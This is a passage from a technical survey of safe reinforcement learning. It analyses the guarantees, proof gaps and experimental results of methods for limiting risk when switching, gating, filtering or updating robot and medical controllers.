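This penalty is the same in every state, unlike a comparison of risks-to-go. In the corridor example, policies 1 and 2 have the same whole-run risk, so their penalties cancel. If dashing earns more reward than waiting, the robot dashes in both corridors however large $c$ is. TRAM can also exclude sources whose risk exceeds a threshold, but a threshold of 0.5 excludes neither policy.

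The main theorem compares the resulting stitched policy $\sigma$ with the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most reward and ignores risk:

$$\big[G_{\pi^*} - c\,\rho(\pi^*)\big] - \big[G_{\sigma} - c\,\rho(\sigma)\big] \le \min_j \Delta_j + 2Kc.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ measures how much the reward that source $j$ was trained on differs from the new one along the route of $\pi^*$, and $K$ limits how quickly risk changes with the time spent in each state and action. This bound doesn't cap the robot's risk, because $\pi^*$ may drive through the no-go zone. The bound also loosens as the designer puts more weight on risk.

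The proof also has a gap. It shows that the stitched policy's *reward* is at least the best source's score, but then applies this inequality to the stitched policy's reward minus its penalty. The argument supports the bound only with an extra $c\,\rho(\sigma)$ on the right-hand side, and $\rho(\sigma)$ is the quantity the designer wants to limit.

Chehade and colleagues do bound the stitched policy's risk separately, in an appendix. Let $\omega_j$ be the share of discounted time for which source $j$ is active, and let $d$ stand for the share of time that a policy spends in each state and action. If $\rho$ is convex, then

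$$\rho(\sigma) \le \sum_j \omega_j\,\rho_j + K\,\Big\|\,d_\sigma - \sum_j \omega_j\,d_j\,\Big\|_1.$$

The last term is the mismatch between what the stitched policy does and an average of the sources. It is zero if the robot picks one source at random at the start and keeps to it. In the corridors, the average of the sources' risks is 0.5 but the stitched policy's risk is 1, so the mismatch term must be at least 0.5. An engineer can estimate the term by running the stitched policy, but could use the same runs to measure directly how often the robot fails.

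They also argue that designers should train the sources for reward alone, because cautious training removes behaviour that a later specification might require. Their proof makes the strong assumption that training with a risk penalty never produces behaviour outside the mixtures of the reward-trained sources. For example, a robot that has learned only the fastest routes to four goals may have no source that takes the detour that cautious training would have found.

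The scores still reduced harm considerably in the experiments. One test used a simulated two-joint arm with four sources, each trained to reach a different goal. When the researchers added a new goal and a danger zone, choosing by reward alone failed in 85% of runs. TRAM failed in 26%, though it finished slightly further from the goal. In a navigation task with a circular no-go zone, TRAM lowered the share of runs that entered the zone from 50.2% to 20.9% over 1,000 runs. These are large improvements for a method that needs no retraining, but TRAM would still exceed a 5% risk limit in both tasks.

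## Guarantees with learned risk estimates and policy updates

The switching theorem assumes that the robot has the exact risk-to-go of each controller. In practice it has only estimates, from a neural network or a batch of simulated runs. Small errors in these estimates can add up to a large increase in risk, because the robot may choose a slightly riskier controller at every step.

### How estimation errors add up

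Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the true risk-to-go, and the robot follows the controller with the lowest estimate. That controller's true risk is at most $2e$ above the lowest true risk $M(s)$, because its own estimate may be $e$ too low and the best controller's $e$ too high. The inequality $T_\sigma M \le M$ from the switching proof then weakens to $T_\sigma M \le M + 2e$. Each further application of $T_\sigma$ adds a term $\gamma$ times the last, so

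$$J^\sigma \le M + 2e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = M + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slack is 2, which makes the bound useless for a probability, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the slack to 0.05 requires $e \le 0.00025$. For a risk between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that accuracy at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, takes about 30 million simulated runs per controller and state.

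The following example attains the bound exactly. A robot drives down an endless corridor of doors using one of two controllers. Controller 1 takes a bumpy shortcut at every odd-numbered door, controller 2 does so at every even-numbered door, and each shortcut carries a risk of 0.0398. At an odd door, the risk-to-go is 2.00 under controller 1 and 1.98 under controller 2, and these values swap at even doors. Estimates within 0.01 of the true values can therefore put both controllers at 1.99 everywhere. If the robot breaks these ties by following controller 1 at odd doors and controller 2 at even ones, it takes every shortcut. Its risk is then $0.0398/0.01 = 3.98$, which is 2 more than the better controller's 1.98.

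### Switching only for a clear gain

The robot can avoid this by staying with its current controller unless another looks better by at least $2e$. With hats for estimates, a switch then satisfies

$$J^{\text{new}} \le \hat J^{\text{new}} + e \le \hat J^{\text{current}} - e \le J^{\text{current}}.$$

No switch raises the true risk-to-go, so the robot's risk is at most that of the controller it chose first. If it chose that controller because the estimated risk was low, the robot's risk from the start is at most $M + 2e$. The slack is now 0.02 instead of 2. In the corridor of doors, the estimated gain is always zero, so the robot never switches and its risk is at most 2.00.

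With this rule, the robot misses some real improvements, since it is certain to detect one only if the true gain is at least $4e$. The same proof works for each of several constraints if the robot switches only when every constraint's estimated gain clears its own margin.

The error bound must also hold for every estimate that the robot uses. Suppose the robot makes two new, independent estimates at each of 100 decisions, and each estimate has a 99% chance of being within $e$ of the true value. The chance that all 200 estimates are within $e$ is 13%.

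Making a policy safer can make this error bound worse, because the training data then contain fewer violations to learn from. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this for learned feasibility functions, which indicate whether a policy can keep within its constraints from a given state. Their bound on the estimation error grows as the share of violating samples falls. The error itself may not grow, but the engineer has to plan for a larger $e$. As a remedy, they train a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first, and correct for the resulting change in the data. Seeking out violations is reasonable in a simulator, but not in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

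Pessimistic predictions can replace a margin. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with a conservative policy, perhaps from a simulator, and learns a probabilistic model of its surroundings. It explores optimistically but falls back on the conservative policy when a pessimistic prediction requires it. The paper proves that the robot stays safe throughout learning.

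Switching policies less often also limits the accumulation of error. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) divide a building into rooms and train a policy for each exit of each room. A planner picks one policy whenever the robot enters a room. If a route passes through five rooms and each estimated success probability is within 0.01 of the true value, the estimate for the whole route is off by at most 0.05, however many steps the robot takes inside each room.

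Delgrange and colleagues prove that statistical guarantees for the separate rooms carry over to the combined controller. They assume that the initial situation in a room depends only on the direction of entry. A forklift following the robot through the door would violate this assumption. In a grid world and a vision-based game, the combined controller's success rate was high and close to the predicted rate.

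### Gating actions by predicted risk

Some runtime methods use learned risks without a margin. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, consider controllers that can't observe everything that matters, such as an insulin controller that doesn't know when its user has eaten. From recent observations and actions, a learned model gives each possible action $a$ a near-term risk $\hat\rho(a)$ between 0 and 1. The controller then follows three rules:

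1. It discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, 0.25 in the insulin tests.
2. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest value.
3. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

Several networks estimate each action's value. If $Q^+$ is the highest of their estimates and $Q^-$ the lowest, the value in the second rule is

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = \big(1-\hat\rho(a)\big)\,Q^+(a) + \hat\rho(a)\,Q^-(a).$$

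Risk lowers this value only where the networks disagree. If they all rate one action at 5.0 and another at 5.1, the controller takes the second, even if the second action's predicted risk is 0.24 and the first's is 0.01. Training partly counteracts this by subtracting a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward.

Liu and colleagues compare an idealised version of the gated value with the value that a controller with full information would use. Informally, they state that the two differ by at most

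$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{history}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{penalty}} + \epsilon_{\text{risk}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The three errors come from using only recent history, from a mismatch between the two risk penalties, and from the risk predictor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and each error equal to 0.01, the bound is 102. The bound also limits value error, not the probability of a violation. The threshold, like the delta-shield, applies to one decision at a time, so even perfect predictions wouldn't control the risk of a whole run.

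The insulin tests ran for 14 days on ten simulated patients in each age group. The table gives the percentage of time blood glucose was in the target range and the percentage it was below 70 mg/dL, a level that is dangerous in the short term. PID is a conventional feedback controller, and the planner tracks a probability for each possible hidden state.

| Controller | Adults, in range | Adults, too low | Adolescents, in range | Adolescents, too low |
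|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 66.6 | 20.3 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 65.7 | 13.8 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 66.3 | 13.3 |
| Planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 56.9 | 10.0 |
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 |

Risk gating kept glucose in range the longest and ran about nine times as fast as the planner. But adults spent nearly twice as much time with low glucose under risk gating as under PPO. The differences in glucose control are also small compared with the variation between patients.

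In 98% of steps, the risk predictor agreed with a later calculation on whether the risk exceeded the threshold. As Liu and colleagues say, that calculation used the controller's own definition of risk, so it isn't an independent medical check. The predicted risk exceeded the threshold in 47.6% of steps. If this figure refers to the doses the controller chose, as the comparison with the realised glucose response suggests, then in almost half of the steps no dose met the threshold and the controller used the third rule to choose.

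Compared with unconstrained PPO, gating cut the average cost from 110 to 37 in one navigation task and from 278 to 106 in a second. The reward fell by more than half in both.

### Filters that adjust to their own errors

A fixed threshold is unreliable if the risk estimates get worse after deployment. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold while the robot runs. Their filter uses a learned safety value, which is higher for safer states and falls below zero when the robot is heading for a failure. If the value $Q(y,u)$ of the task controller's action $u$ in state $y$ is too low, a learned backup policy takes over.

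One step later, the filter has a new observation and can calculate a better value for the action it carried out. It records how far the original estimate was too optimistic. From these past errors it takes a quantile $q$, such as the error that 80% of the records stay below, and accepts the next task action only if

$$Q(y,u) \ge q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,l(y),$$

where $l(y)$ is the current distance to the nearest obstacle and $\varepsilon$ is the required safety value.

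The quantile changes as well. If the target error rate is $\alpha$, the filter uses the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile at step $t$ and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded $q$ and 0 otherwise. In the car experiment, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each such error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and makes the filter stricter, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error.

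An existing theorem on adaptive conformal inference guarantees this rate even if conditions change during the run. With these settings and $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the observed rate must be within 17 percentage points of 20% after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000 steps. Huriot and colleagues use the theorem to derive that, in the long run, task actions lead to a safety value below $\varepsilon$ in at most about a fraction $\alpha$ of all steps.

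They also conclude that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the steps *taken by the task controller* meet the requirement, which does not follow. If the backup policy acted safely in four out of every five steps and the task controller acted unsafely in the fifth, the overall error rate would be 20%, but the task controller's error rate would be 100%.

A long-run average also allows errors to cluster. After many accurate predictions, $\alpha_t$ can reach 1, and about 25 consecutive errors can then occur before the filter is certain to switch to the backup policy. The theorem concerns the learned safety value rather than actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues state that they do not certify the backup policy, and they call the result a soft guarantee.

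In a harder navigation task, they ran each controller 25 times for 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Steps with a low safety value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter had far fewer low-value steps than the fixed threshold while using the backup policy only slightly more. Both filters prevented the robot from reaching most of its goals. In the car experiment, random changes to speed and steering made the learned values less accurate, and the adaptive filter again had fewer low-value steps. When only the steering varied, it had 1.7 per run, compared with 4.8 for the fixed threshold. The learned model rated the safety of the steps in both experiments, so hazards it failed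 to recognize affected the evaluation as well as the filter.

### Limiting how far a policy may move

An engineer can change a policy without estimating the new policy's risk by starting from a baseline policy with a good safety record and limiting the change. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) first run the baseline policy $N$ times. If no run fails, its failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$. For example, 299 runs without a failure establish a 1% limit with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the same guarantee requires 473 runs in total.

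The new policy $\pi$ must then satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le c\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every action and state},$$

for some $c$ of at least 1. The probability of a particular run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so over $T$ steps no run becomes more than $c^T$ times as likely. Adding up the runs that fail gives

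$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{failure}) \le c^T\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{base}}(\text{failure}).$$

With a baseline failure probability of 1%, $c = 1.05$ and 50 steps, the bound is $0.01 \times 1.05^{50} = 11.5\%$. It exceeds 100% from 95 steps on. Keeping the bound within 5% over 50 steps requires $c$ to be at most about 1.033.

How close the true risk comes to the bound depends on how failures happen. Suppose a run fails only if the robot drives fast at all 50 steps, and the baseline does so with probability 0.912 at each step, which gives a 1% risk. If the new policy drives fast with probability $1.05 \times 0.912$ at each step, its risk is 11.5%. If a single choice causes every failure, the true risk rises only to 1.05%, but the bound is the same.

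The permitted change is also small. If both policies draw a steering angle from a normal distribution and $c = 1.05$, the average angle can move by at most about 5% of the baseline's standard deviation, and only if the new policy's steering varies less than the baseline's. The new policy also cannot take any action that the baseline never takes. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound suits short runs. They enforce the ratio limit by replacing each proposed action distribution with the closest permitted one, which also works during training.

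Since the argument applies to any set of runs, it covers each constraint separately. If the baseline has a 0.5% collision risk and a 1% overheating risk, the limits after 50 steps are 5.7% and 11.5%. The method needs neither the transition probabilities nor an accurate risk estimate for each state. However, it allows a higher risk than the baseline's, so it does not provide a no-riskier guarantee.

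An older approach limits each training update instead of the distance from a fixed baseline. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the solution to a particular optimisation problem raises the return and satisfies the constraints. Their algorithm, CPO, approximates that problem, and the networks it trained approximately satisfied the constraints. The theory gives each risk its own limit but allows the risk to rise towards it. For example, training may raise a policy's expected collision cost from 0.02 to 0.1 if the limit is 0.1. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2025) argues that existing methods either sacrifice reward or allow unsafe policies during training. It changes the trust region, which is the set of policies that an update may reach.

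### When the task and risk gradients conflict

The task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ is the direction in the policy's parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest, and $g_{\text{risk}}$ is the direction that lowers the risk fastest. The gradients conflict if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, which makes their inner product negative. A training step along either one then makes the other objective worse.

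Hao and colleagues handle such conflicts with cone-constrained policy optimisation. Their risk is the Constraint Aggregation Function, averaged over starting states. When the gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_{\text{task}}^+ = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{risk}}, \qquad g_{\text{risk}}^+ = g_{\text{risk}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{task}}.$$

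Suppose the policy has two parameters, $g_{\text{task}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{risk}} = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. Their sum is $(0, 1)$, which gives no first-order gain in reward. If the task gradient counts double, the sum is $(1, 1)$, which gives no first-order reduction in risk. The projected directions are

$$g_{\text{task}}^+ = (1,0) + \tfrac12(-1,1) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad g_{\text{risk}}^+ = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,\,1).$$

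The first is perpendicular to $g_{\text{risk}}$ and the second to $g_{\text{task}}$, so a small step along either improves one objective and leaves the other almost unchanged. A small step along any mixture with positive weights therefore improves both. Hao and colleagues choose the weights, here 0.586 and 0.414, so that the two contributions have equal length. The resulting update direction is $(0.293, 0.707)$, and its inner product is 0.293 with the task gradient and 0.414 with the risk gradient.

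These figures describe only very small steps, because gradients change as the parameters move. Suppose that, over a distance $d$ in parameter space, the task gradient changes by at most $L_{\text{task}}\,d$ and the risk gradient by at most $L_{\text{risk}}\,d$. Hao and colleagues prove that a conflicting update raises the reward and lowers the risk if the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$0 < \eta < \min\left\{\frac{1}{2L_{\text{task}}},\; \frac{1}{2L_{\text{risk}}}\right\}.$$

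With $L_{\text{task}} = 4$ and $L_{\text{risk}} = 10$, the limit is 0.05. At a step size of 0.04, the risk in the example falls by at least $0.04 \times 0.414 - 5 \times 0.04^2 \times 0.586 = 0.012$. At 0.2, by the same calculation, it could rise by as much as 0.034. The angle between the gradients affects the gains but not the limit. At 170 degrees, both first-order gains are about 3% of what they would be just above 90 degrees. If the gradients are almost exactly opposed, the algorithm follows the risk gradient alone.

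The proof requires exact gradients. If the true risk gradient in the example were $(-1, 0.3)$ instead of the estimated $(-1, 1)$, its inner product with the update would be −0.08, so a small step would raise the risk. Hao and colleagues assume that the sampled gradients approach the exact ones as the sampling and evaluation errors vanish. But their estimator omits the discount and survival weights in the exact gradient, so more data alone would not generally make it exact. They call this omission a standard simplification.

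Updates without a conflict do not have the same guarantee. In these updates, the algorithm adds the task gradient to a multiple of the risk gradient. If the risk gradient is tiny, the change in the gradients over a long task step can outweigh the first-order reduction in risk. The convergence proof allows for this and limits how much the risk can rise.

Under that theorem, the policy reaches nearly the lowest attainable risk after finitely many updates and stays there. It later reaches a point where it can no longer improve much at the task without raising the risk. The theorem also assumes that the risk gradient becomes small only near the lowest risk. Hao and colleagues justify this assumption for policies stored as finite tables but not for neural networks. The lowest attainable risk may itself be high.

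In the braking experiment, a car approaches an obstacle and must stop in time without braking more than necessary. After 1,600 updates, the policy from the cone method stopped in time from all 15 starting states, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. Three other methods failed from at least one state. If the 15 states had been a random sample, 15 successes would show only that the failure rate is at most 18%, at 95% confidence.

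Hao and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated navigation tasks. The table compares it with CPO and with PCRPO, an earlier projection method with fixed equal weights. According to Hao and colleagues, PCRPO's guarantee covers only the sum of the two objectives. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the reward.

| Task | Cone method | CPO | PCRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
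| PointGoal | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 42.8%, 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 11.9%, 24.9 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 16.8%, 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 6.6%, 15.2 |

The cone method had the fewest violations of the three in every task, usually with little loss of reward. The comparison is a little unfair to CPO, which limits an average cost and may stay within that limit despite frequent violations. The results also describe only the end of training, so they don't show how many individual updates raised the risk, which the theorem on conflicting updates concerns.

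*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) gives safety more priority. Its update also mixes the two gradients, but it first secures a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, then uses the rest of the step to improve the reward.

### Guarantees for each constraint

The cone guarantee covers only the merged risk, so an update may raise the collision risk if it lowers the overheating risk enough. A guarantee for each constraint needs a direction that improves the task and lowers every risk at once, which may not exist. Suppose the gradients for increasing reward, reducing collisions and reducing overheating have equal length and point 120 degrees apart in a plane. They add up to zero, so any direction's inner products with them also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

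Such cancellation is common with only two parameters. In a network with thousands of parameters, a few gradients rarely cancel exactly, so there is usually a direction that improves all the objectives, but the improvement may be very small. An engineer could also stop improving the task for a while and reduce the risks first.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves a policy gradually towards meeting its limits, without requiring it to meet them after every update. Each update first calculates improved action probabilities without a network, then trains the network to copy them. The paper proves that the calculated probabilities move closer to the set of safe policies and that this class of methods converges to that set.

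MPO, a standard algorithm, has the same two stages. As Milosevic and colleagues describe it, the first multiplies the current probability of each action by $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The temperature $\beta$ limits the average change. For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to drive fast or slowly, and $Q$ is 0 for driving fast and 1 for driving slowly. A temperature of 1 changes the probabilities to 27% fast and 73% slow. If the network trained to copy them produces 35% and 65% instead, the calculated probabilities satisfy a rule that the robot may drive fast at most 30% of the time, but the policy the robot uses violates it.

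A policy can also move closer to a safe set while one of its risks rises. Suppose the distance is the length of the vector of excess risks. If the excesses change from (0.4, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.22, but the policy now breaks the second limit, which it used to meet. Mattick and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of carefully tuned competitors, with more stable early training.

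### Improving a policy from fixed data

An engineer sometimes has only a log of past runs and can't test a new policy before using it. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts from the policy that produced the data and limits how much the action probabilities may change. In each state, it picks the permitted probabilities that give the largest estimated gain in reward. The robot can do this calculation when it reaches the state, so no network has to be trained to reproduce the result. The paper guarantees an improvement at least when the old policy's action values are estimated perfectly.

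The baseline test for several constraints can do the same for risk, with the old policy as the baseline $B$. In terms of changes in probability, it requires that, in every state,

$$\sum_a \big[\sigma(a \mid s) - B(a \mid s)\big]\,Q_k^B(s,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } k.$$

Actions whose probability stays the same contribute nothing to this sum, so an engineer who keeps the probabilities of rarely recorded actions fixed needs accurate estimates only for the other actions.

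Suppose the new policy moves some probability from action $a$ to action $b$, and each estimated action risk is within $e$ of the truth. To be sure that no risk rises, the estimated risk of $b$ must be at least $2e$ lower than that of $a$ on every constraint, however little probability moves. This is hard to satisfy with several constraints. For example, if $b$ prevents collisions but has no effect on heat, it would usually fail because its estimated heat risk would be about the same as that of $a$.

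If the engineer accepts a small rise, moving less probability does help. Suppose $b$ only has to look at least as safe as $a$ on every constraint, and the policy moves at most a share $p$ of the probability in each state. The error then adds at most $2pe$ at each step, so

$$J_k^\sigma \le J_k^B + \frac{2pe}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, moving 1% of the probability gives a slack of 0.02 on each constraint. Moving all of it gives a slack of 2, the same as careless switching.

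Estimating the risks still takes a lot of data. For risks between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 independent runs to estimate one action risk to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. For all the estimates across 1,000 state-action pairs and two constraints to be this accurate at once, with the same overall confidence, each pair needs about 56,400 runs. Ten constraints would raise this only to about 64,500, because the same runs can be used for every constraint. Covering more states and actions increases the total much more, because each new pair needs its own runs.
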